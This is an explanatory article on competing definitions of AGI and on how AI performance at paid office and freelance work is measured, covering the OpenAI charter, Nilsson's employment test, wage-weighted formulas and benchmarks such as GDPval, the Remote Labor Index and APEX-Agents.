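# Hard problems or routine work: how the choice of test decides what counts as AGI

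## What AGI has meant and what a definition must specify

Researchers and companies use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a machine with broad human-level ability, but they agree on little beyond that. No test of AGI is generally accepted, and people who look at the same results can disagree about whether such a machine already exists.

Two results from November 2026 show the difficulty. AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed several other hard results from the same ten days. The same month, the AI company Anthropic released a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects on which an AI agent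 passes if its work is at least as good as a professional's. The model fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and the three other models with scores in Anthropic's table fell short on about eight in ten.

People who define AGI as the ability to make discoveries will give most weight to the proof, while those who define it as the ability to do people's jobs will conclude from the freelance score that AGI is still some way off.

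### Where the term came from

The earliest known definition of AGI comes from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. It describes AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include organising a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a machine had to be able to replace a human brain at work, but it did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

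AI researchers got the term by a different route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects and needed a title. Their working title, "Real AI", would have annoyed researchers whose AI was less ambitious. "Strong AI" implied that other AI was weak, which did not fit Deep Blue, the program that had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that when he asked for suggestions, Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper.

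The book came out in 2007. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, quote its definition: systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. So the term had two meanings before it had many users. For Gubrud the point was replacing people at work, and for Goertzel and Pennachin a large part of it was learning. (Burnell and colleagues also quote Gubrud's definition, but without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a theory of intelligence than it was.)

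Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that computer scientists who adopted the term "AGI" often thought their colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks such as games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that the "narrow" work on games later helped the field advance. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel recalled discovering at a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, how many researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them for fear of harming their reputations. Annual AGI conferences began in 2008.

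Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI wrote it into its charter in 2018, and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that it has since influenced trillions of dollars of investment while its meaning shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that personally "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by an association that Goertzel once chaired, points out that neither executive gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Goertzel, who had also been using Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do alone.

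### Generality and level

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does each one. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, could attempt almost any task that can be put into words, but did much of it poorly.

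Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", turned the distinction into a grid. One side of the grid is generality, either narrow or general. The other side is level. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general and merely emerging, because they reached the competent level on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but not on most. (The calculator gets a place outside AI altogether on this grid, so AlphaFold is the better example there.)

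Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. It follows that nobody can say how general a system is without first naming the level. For a given set of tasks:

G(p) = (number of tasks on which the system reaches level p) ÷ (number of tasks in the set)

A system is then AGI at level p if G(p) is at least the threshold t. Raising p never increases G. In a made-up example, the set holds 100 tasks and t is 80%. A calculator passes one task at every level, so its G is always 1% and it never qualifies. An early chatbot might match an unskilled person on 90 of the tasks and the median skilled adult on 20. It would be AGI at the lower level but far below the threshold at the higher one.

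Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, which means accepting a low p. Agüera y Arcas reasons that once a program has mastered language, there is no end to what a user can ask of it. Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough without performance, so a model that writes code or does mathematics but cannot be relied on to get it right is not yet general enough. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas complains, many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, which sets p above every human.

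### The five choices

To work out G for a real system, someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the test conditions, a way to combine the scores, and the threshold.

The tasks have changed most over the years. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and according to Mitchell in Scientific American, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

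In practice, testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks kept private, since a system that has seen the answers in its training data can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. They also want some tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and others at the limit of human ability.

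Grading can be expensive, so testers tend to favour checkable tasks, those whose results someone can judge right or wrong cheaply and reliably. A formal proof is the clearest case, because a computer can verify every step. A report for a client is much harder to check, because somebody has to read it and two readers may disagree. Morris and colleagues warn that measures which are easy to automate can miss the skills people would value in an AGI, and suspect that open-ended tasks, though harder to score, are closer to real life. A benchmark made up only of checkable tasks may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system would do the rest of a job.

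The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much as the choice of task. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For every level above "Emerging", Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people fluent in English. Most adults have never drafted a contract, for example, so a system could do it better than nearly all of them but worse than almost every lawyer.

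Test conditions are easy to overlook and can decide the result. One such condition is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the organisers' tests of Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

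OpenAI had seen the same effect in July 2026 with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, but did badly on the puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the harness. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compression switched on.

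Burnell and colleagues recommend scoring the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. A similar question is whether the humans used for comparison should also have tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

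The conditions also include time and autonomy. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct. VentureBeat stresses that people set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the mathematical and scientific results of November 2026. Someone who requires an AGI to choose its own problems will give those results less weight than someone who cares only whether they include new mathematics.

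Some proposed tests go further and require an effect on the world. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives two examples, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Morris and colleagues argue against requiring deployment, because law, ethics or custom can keep a machine from doing work it is able to do.

The same scores can produce different verdicts depending on how they are combined. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Anthropic's table lists the same model at 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. With a threshold of 50%, Astra passes if the two scores are averaged, at 59.2%, but fails if it must reach the threshold on each benchmark. The average is also dubious because it treats a percentage point of mathematics as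 equal to a percentage point of freelance work, which no one has shown to be true. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a profile that places a system separately within the human range on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

A definition also needs a rule for repeated attempts, because a system can succeed at a task once and fail on the next try. A tester who records only the best attempt will miss the system's reliability, which is how often it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. Testers also cannot combine the achievements of different systems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so, as the AGI Society notes, it is not evidence of what Astra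 can do by itself.

The threshold is usually the vaguest part of a definition. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent and still have gaps. They decline to give a figure. METR uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". That could mean 80% or 99%, and it might take years of progress to get from one to the other.

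| Choice | Gubrud | Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Burnell and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Industrial and military operations | Wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Ten mental faculties | Non-physical work, including months-long projects |
| Comparison human | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Median adult with the relevant skill | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Expert |
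| Conditions | Open | Tools may depend on the task; no deployment needed | Same instructions, answer format and tools for people and AI | Open |
| Combining scores | Open | Count of tasks passed | Separate percentile for each faculty | Share of work automated |
| Threshold | "Essentially any phase" | Very high share, no figure | No single line; above the median on all ten faculties is one landmark | "Vast majority" |

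### Three families of definition

Most definitions of AGI belong to one of three families, which differ primarily in the tasks a system must do. Under a work-based definition, a system is AGI when it can do most economically valuable work, roughly the wording of OpenAI's charter. Under a learning-based definition, it is AGI when it can learn new tasks as efficiently as a human. Under a discovery-based definition, it is AGI only when it can produce new knowledge or inventions.

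Choosing a family of definitions leaves most other decisions open. The charter and METR both define AGI by work, but the charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most" valuable work, while METR requires expert-level automation of nearly all non-physical work. A system could meet the charter's definition years before it met METR's.

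## Defining AGI as the ability to do most paid work

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI gave the best-known work-based definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. Holding OpenAI to that promise would require knowing what the definition means, but each phrase in it is open to interpretation.

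### The charter phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a worker to direct them. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the accountant still decides what goes into it. OpenAI does not say how long a system must work alone or how much help it may ask for. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which compares families of AGI definitions, Aguilera Briones (2026) objects that the charter mentions autonomy without giving any condition a tester could verify. Requiring zero supervision would be odd, since human employees also get instructions and corrections.

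OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a hundred programs that each did one job might qualify together. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that OpenAI's wording, unlike most definitions of AGI, does not explicitly stress generality. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) stay close to the charter but add that the work must span a wide range of domains. They also require only that systems work "at or above human level", rather than outperform people.

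*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" with Google's "at least as capable as humans". A machine exactly as good as the people now doing each job would meet Google's standard but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also does not say whether outperforming humans means doing better work or offering better value for money. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but finishes in seconds at a thousandth of the price would outperform the professional only in the second sense.

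"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that somebody pays for. A nanny's work then counts, but the same work done by a parent at home doesn't. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call this a normative assumption because it treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, similarly said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a government doubled nurses' pay, the share of valuable work that a given machine could do would change even if the machine stayed the same.

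OpenAI has not settled these questions since. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter had. In September, Greg Brockman ended the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether the model counted as AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

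### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of testing machines by whether they can do jobs is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal, under which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress towards human-level AI would be the "fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

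Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 entries (Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, but also maid, roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

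Nilsson's test is easier than the charter's in that "acceptably" is a lower bar than "outperform", so a program that proofreads about as well as an ordinary proofreader gets credit for the job. But it is also harder, because Nilsson counted physical work in full. Nine of the 22 jobs are mainly manual: maid, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, engine repairer, machine assembler, security guard and hand packer. A system without a body would score at most 13 out of 22, or 59%, and that generously includes the tour guide and lodging manager jobs.

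He also gave machines credit for work they could do, even if no employer used them for it. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his reason, which is that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

To make the test usable, MIRI suggested a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It admitted that this was a little unfair, because no single person could pass them all, but an AGI ought to be able to train itself for each exam much faster than a person.

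Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a trial period to an exam. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he describes an "economic Turing test", an idea he credits to someone else. An employer takes on an agent for one or three months. If the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. A trial of that length would show things that an exam misses, such as whether the agent remembers a client's request weeks later.

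### Share of wages

Nilsson counted each job once. Mann would weight them by money, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods, and would set the pass mark at 50% of "money-weighted jobs". The charter's phrase "economically valuable" points to a similar calculation, which works best at the level of tasks:

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the total wages employers pay for task i in a year, and aᵢ is 1 if AI does the task at least as well as the people paid to do it, and 0 otherwise. (On a strict reading of "outperform", AI would have to do it better.) The system is AGI if S is above the threshold t, and the ordinary meaning of "most" puts t at 50%.

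*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does the first part of this calculation for 220 real tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It values each task at the hours an expert needed multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, so a report that takes six hours at $50 an hour is worth $300. That is the value of writing the report once, but wᵢ also depends on how many such reports employers pay for in a year. Wage statistics generally cover occupations rather than tasks, so anyone applying the formula to a whole economy has to estimate how workers divide their time among tasks.

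Whether a system can do most paid work can depend on the unit used to count work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations, each made up of five tasks that take equal time.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay | Tasks AI can do | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 10 | $50,000 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Lawyers | 25 | $140,000 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Nurses | 15 | $80,000 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
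| Builders | 20 | $50,000 | 0 of 5 | 5 |
| Cleaners | 30 | $30,000 | 0 of 5 | 5 |

The AI can do none of the physical tasks. With a threshold of 50%, the same machine gets these results:

| Unit counted | Calculation | Share | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 11 of 25 | 44% | No |
| Whole occupations | 1 of 5 | 20% | No |
| Workers in those occupations | 10 of 100 | 10% | No |
| Wages | $3.78m of $7.10m | 53% | Yes |
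| Wages for non-physical tasks | $3.78m of $4.48m | 84% | Yes |

Counting whole occupations is a strict test because an AI that can't do one task, such as arguing in court, gets no credit for any lawyer's job. It also fits poorly with how automation tends to work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes in its review of labour research that automation usually changes which tasks make up a job and seldom eliminates the occupation.

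Weighting work by wages counts an hour of a lawyer's time nearly five times as much as an hour of a cleaner's, which favors an AI that is good at well-paid work. OnLabor's *Why AI might not take your job just yet* reports an estimate that the likelihood of automation by ChatGPT and similar early systems generally rose with salary and skill. The same estimate found that these systems could do about half the tasks of one in five American employees. That figure is long out of date as a measure of AI, but it could easily be misread as saying that AI can replace 20% of workers. Half the tasks of a fifth of the workforce is closer to a tenth of all work, and it need not include one complete job.

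In the example, leaving out physical work raises the wage share from 53% to 84%, with no change in the AI. METR's definition leaves it out, and so does *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which counts only "economically useful cognitive work". OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a person who cites the charter but tests only what a machine can do at a computer is using an easier definition than the charter's.

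### The moving target

The discussion so far has treated the economic value of each kind of work as fixed. Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that it cannot be, because once a machine outperforms people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. A thousand years ago most people farmed, and nobody could have imagined that their descendants would be management consultants or rheumatologists. Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that a technology will be better than people at work they invent in response to that technology.

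He also imagines a language model sent back to the distant past with a computer and a large battery. It could advise people on farming, but it could not milk a cow or bring in the harvest, and a poor economy can support only a few advisers. In the formula, every aᵢ is the same as today, but the weights are completely different, so S is close to zero.

The same thing can happen in the future. Suppose customers spend $100 on work, $60 of it on office work and $40 on everything else, and all of this money goes to wages. An AI that masters only office work would score 60% and count as AGI under this definition.

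The price of office work then falls by 90%. Customers buy two and a half times as much of it, but their bill drops from $60 to $15 (60 × 0.1 × 2.5). They spend the other $45 on things the AI cannot do, perhaps nursing, building and live music, which now account for $85 of every $100 spent. The AI's score has fallen to 15%, so it no longer counts as AGI by this definition, even though its code is unchanged and it does far more office work than before.

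The size of the fall depends on demand. If customers had bought ten times as much office work at a tenth of the price, they would still be spending $60 on it and the AI would still pass. In farming, demand did not rise enough to offset lower prices, because people can eat only so much. Office work could follow either pattern, because a company may want far more software once it is cheap but needs only one set of annual accounts.

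A second problem is that, when the formula uses wages, an AI that completely took over an occupation would lose credit for it. If machines do all the office work, nobody earns wages for it, so its wᵢ drops to zero however much customers buy. The example therefore had to switch from wages to spending, which includes what customers pay for the machines' work.

Togelius's objection also assumes that people will keep finding work that machines cannot do. The record so far supports him. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo observes that people still work in areas where AI has had a large impact, but have moved to tasks such as setting goals and monitoring the machines. *Will we ever run out of new jobs* gives a similar account of the history of automation but leaves the long run open, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cautions that new work does not appear automatically. Togelius's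 case is strong against a machine with a fixed set of skills but much weaker against one that learns, because an AI that could learn each new job as quickly as people invented it would keep passing, whatever happened to the weights.

### Two repairs

One way to stop the target from moving is to fix the list of jobs at a given year, as forecasters and risk researchers often do. Aguilera Briones describes their usual threshold as the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers adopt the system. With fixed job weights, the AI in the example scores 60% both before and after prices fall, which meets a threshold of "most" but not one of 90%.

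A fixed list of work becomes outdated. If an official in a farming country had defined AGI by the work of the day when 70% of wages went to farm labour, driverless tractors and milking robots would now qualify, though hardly anyone would call them generally intelligent. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" would not exclude these machines, because they can work alone. A definition with a fixed list therefore needs a separate requirement of breadth, like the one Sarma and colleagues added. Updating the list every few years, as statisticians do with their baskets of goods, would keep it relevant, but the standard for AGI would then change over time again.

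Feasibility is also hard to establish. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone can settle whether a machine could do a job until it has been deployed. Mann's trial period is a small deployment, but a tester could run such trials on a sample of jobs long before the whole economy had changed.

The other way to fix the definition is to wait until the economy has adjusted and ask whether AI does most of the valuable work then. This test is much harder to pass, and the AI in the example fails it, as it should if AGI is supposed to mean that people have little labor left to sell. The test also fits how people talk, since workers who spend their days on things no machine can do are unlikely to agree that machines do most of the work.

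But adjustment can take decades, so the result would come too late for anyone who had to prepare for AGI. And if the measure is AI's share of spending, the score can fall as the AI improves. If an AI did all the world's office work at a hundredth of the old price, and customers bought two and a half times as much of it, the AI's share of spending would be only 1.5%, which would make it look like a minor technology.

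The fixed list works better for deciding whether a particular machine is AGI, because the result changes only when the machine does. The adjusted measure is more informative about how the economy has changed.

### Market value and intelligence

Neither repair answers the more basic objection that market value is not a cognitive property. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap or fast, without matching any of the worker's thinking. Nilsson's list of jobs includes dishwasher, for example, and restaurants have long had machines that do much of that work. A machine can also match human thinking on tasks that nobody is paid to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates cognitive ability from market value. It defines "human-level AI" by the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, sets "economy-level AI" aside, and leaves out specialised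 know-how that matters mainly because it pays.

Under wage weighting, the ability to settle famous conjectures adds almost nothing to S, because employers pay very few people to prove theorems. Reliable invoice processing would add more. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as the capacity for difficult thought will find this ranking absurd.

The usual reply is that effects on work are what society cares about. A finance ministry worried about unemployment and tax revenue has more use for the share of wages paid for work that machines could do than for the machines' percentile on a memory test. Aguilera Briones considers this the best defence of work-based definitions and accepts them for forecasting effects on labour, but holds that using them as a direct measure of cognition requires further argument.

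The measure is incomplete even as a forecast of those effects, because unemployment depends on how employers use machines, and S records only what the machines could do. Sarma and colleagues note that in surveys, AI researchers expect full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, decades later than machines that can do every task.

The reply is a good reason to measure the share of paid work that AI can do, but it does not show that the result should be called "general intelligence". Mann keeps the money-weighted test but calls a system that passes it "transformative AI", because he finds "AGI" too loaded.

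## How AI's performance at office and freelance work is measured

OpenAI's charter definition of AGI would require testing an AI system on most economically valuable work, which nobody has done. Researchers instead test samples, usually of a few hundred tasks, and the result depends heavily on the sample. In February 2026, the best AI work was at least as good as a professional's on 74% of the tasks in one benchmark and 4% in another, although both were meant to measure paid work.

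### GDPval

The benchmark with the high score is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes some of the published tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client, using an Excel price list and international standards that have to be looked up. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

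The AI receives a written brief and often some reference files. It can search the web but can't ask questions, and it hands in one finished piece of work. Experts doing the same tasks needed an average of seven hours per task.

Human experts then compare the AI's work with the professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is:

score = (wins + ties) ÷ comparisons

The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half the time. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

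A score of 100% would mean the AI never lost to the professional, which is a higher standard than being as good as one. If a second, equally skilled professional did the same tasks and 14% of the comparisons were ties, each would win 43%, and the second would score 57% (43% wins plus 14% ties). The graders therefore rated a model at 74% well above the average expert, though it still did worse than the expert on about a quarter of the tasks. The win rate does not record how serious those losses were, so a slightly clumsy price quote counts the same as one with the wrong price.

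Newer models score higher still on the published tasks, but some of the gain may come from familiarity. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made tasks, wrote new ones in the style of GDPval and kept them private. Every model on its leaderboard did worse on them:

| Model | Published tasks | New private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
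| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last of the five models on the published tasks to first on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, but difficulty alone should have left the models in roughly the same order. The other four seem to have learned something specific to the published tasks, or about what their graders like.

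### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, takes its tasks from freelance projects that clients had already paid for. The researchers found the freelancers through the platform Upwork. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours on the average project.

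Graders had to be able to judge the result by looking or listening, so the collection leans towards design, video, audio and architecture. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features, and the job took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular group of instruments.

The AI receives the client's brief and files, and has one chance to deliver. In the original tests, three evaluators compared the AI's work with what the freelancer had delivered and decided whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". (A second freelancer of equal skill would not reach 100% here either, for the same reason as on GDPval, so 41% is closer to human level than it looks.)

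The best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in October 2025. The top score was still only 4% in February 2026. Eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2.

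Some of this rise came from better test conditions rather than better models. In the first tests, agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The testers later extended the time and installed more programs, and the Center for AI Safety also credits the mid-2026 results partly to a stronger harness. But the extra time and software alone did not do much. Brand and Burnham point out that Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only 4%.

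### Why the two scores were so far apart

In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a tie counts in the AI's favour, so grading probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. Brand and Burnham treat the two scores as directly comparable because the grading is so similar. The instructions are also about equally complete, as both tests supply everything the AI needs and little else.

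Length is a more plausible explanation, since a 29-hour project has more places to go wrong than a seven-hour one. For a rough estimate of its effect, suppose that a model completes seven hours' worth of work without a disqualifying mistake 74% of the time, and that such mistakes are equally likely in every hour. Its chance of completing 29 hours' worth is then 0.74 raised to the power 29/7, or about 29%. The actual score was 4%, so length can't be the only reason.

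Results on a third benchmark, Mercor's APEX-Agents, are also evidence against task length as the main explanation for low scores. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take a person only two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Experts' own, 44 occupations | Real freelance projects | Experts' own, three professions |
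| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Usual output | Text and Office files | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Mostly short text answers |
| Grader | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

APEX-Agents is hard for other reasons. The AI has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about other clients. The task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the 30% score probably understates how well a model would do on ordinary work in these professions.

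GDPval mostly requires documents, which suited models in early 2026 because they were much better at text than at pictures and sound. The Remote Labor Index requires work such as Photoshop files and technical drawings, but the test computers ran Linux, which does not support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. The models had to use free substitutes, which would have slowed a human freelancer too. In one version of the harness, they also had to use a separate video generator that was bad at drawing text, and they lost marks for its mistakes.

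The 4% result on the Remote Labor Index was a fair measure of whether a client could have handed its projects to an AI agent at the time, but a poor one of whether AI could do a typical hour of office work. GDPval's tasks are closer to that, although its tidy briefs make them easier than they would be in an office. Neither test covers "economically valuable work" in general. Brand and Burnham note that there is far more remote labour than the Remote Labor Index contains, and that GDP has many more sources than GDPval covers.

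They also expected AI systems that score high on such benchmarks to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time describing tasks and checking results.

### Epoch AI's real-work study

Epoch AI tried a more direct test by giving models its own employees' work, starting with that of researcher Anson Ho. For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in February 2026, Ho picked tasks from his job and gave them to the best agents then available, which failed all of them.

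In October, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale, testing six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the background and use the tools themselves, as an employee would. Staff graded the results by hand with a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain, and applied the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

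*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. Fable 5.2 had risen to 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was at 65%, no higher than its predecessor. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task. They came closest in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor.

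Fable 5.2 therefore scored 82% when counting points on the rubric and zero when counting finished tasks. Both figures can be right because a research article can earn most of its points for correct data, clear charts and proper references, but an editor would still send it back if it buried the finding that made it worth writing. An 82% draft may save hours of work for someone who plans to finish the job personally, but an employer who wants to do without the researcher needs a model that can finish the task.

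The models' weaknesses were mainly in judgment. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which results were important. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because a model is unlikely to revise a draft it already rates as the best.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had a similar experience when he asked Fable 5.2 to turn W. H. Auden's famously demanding 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not identified any of them on its own. Mollick was not always sure whether to blame the model,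 his instructions or a difference in taste.

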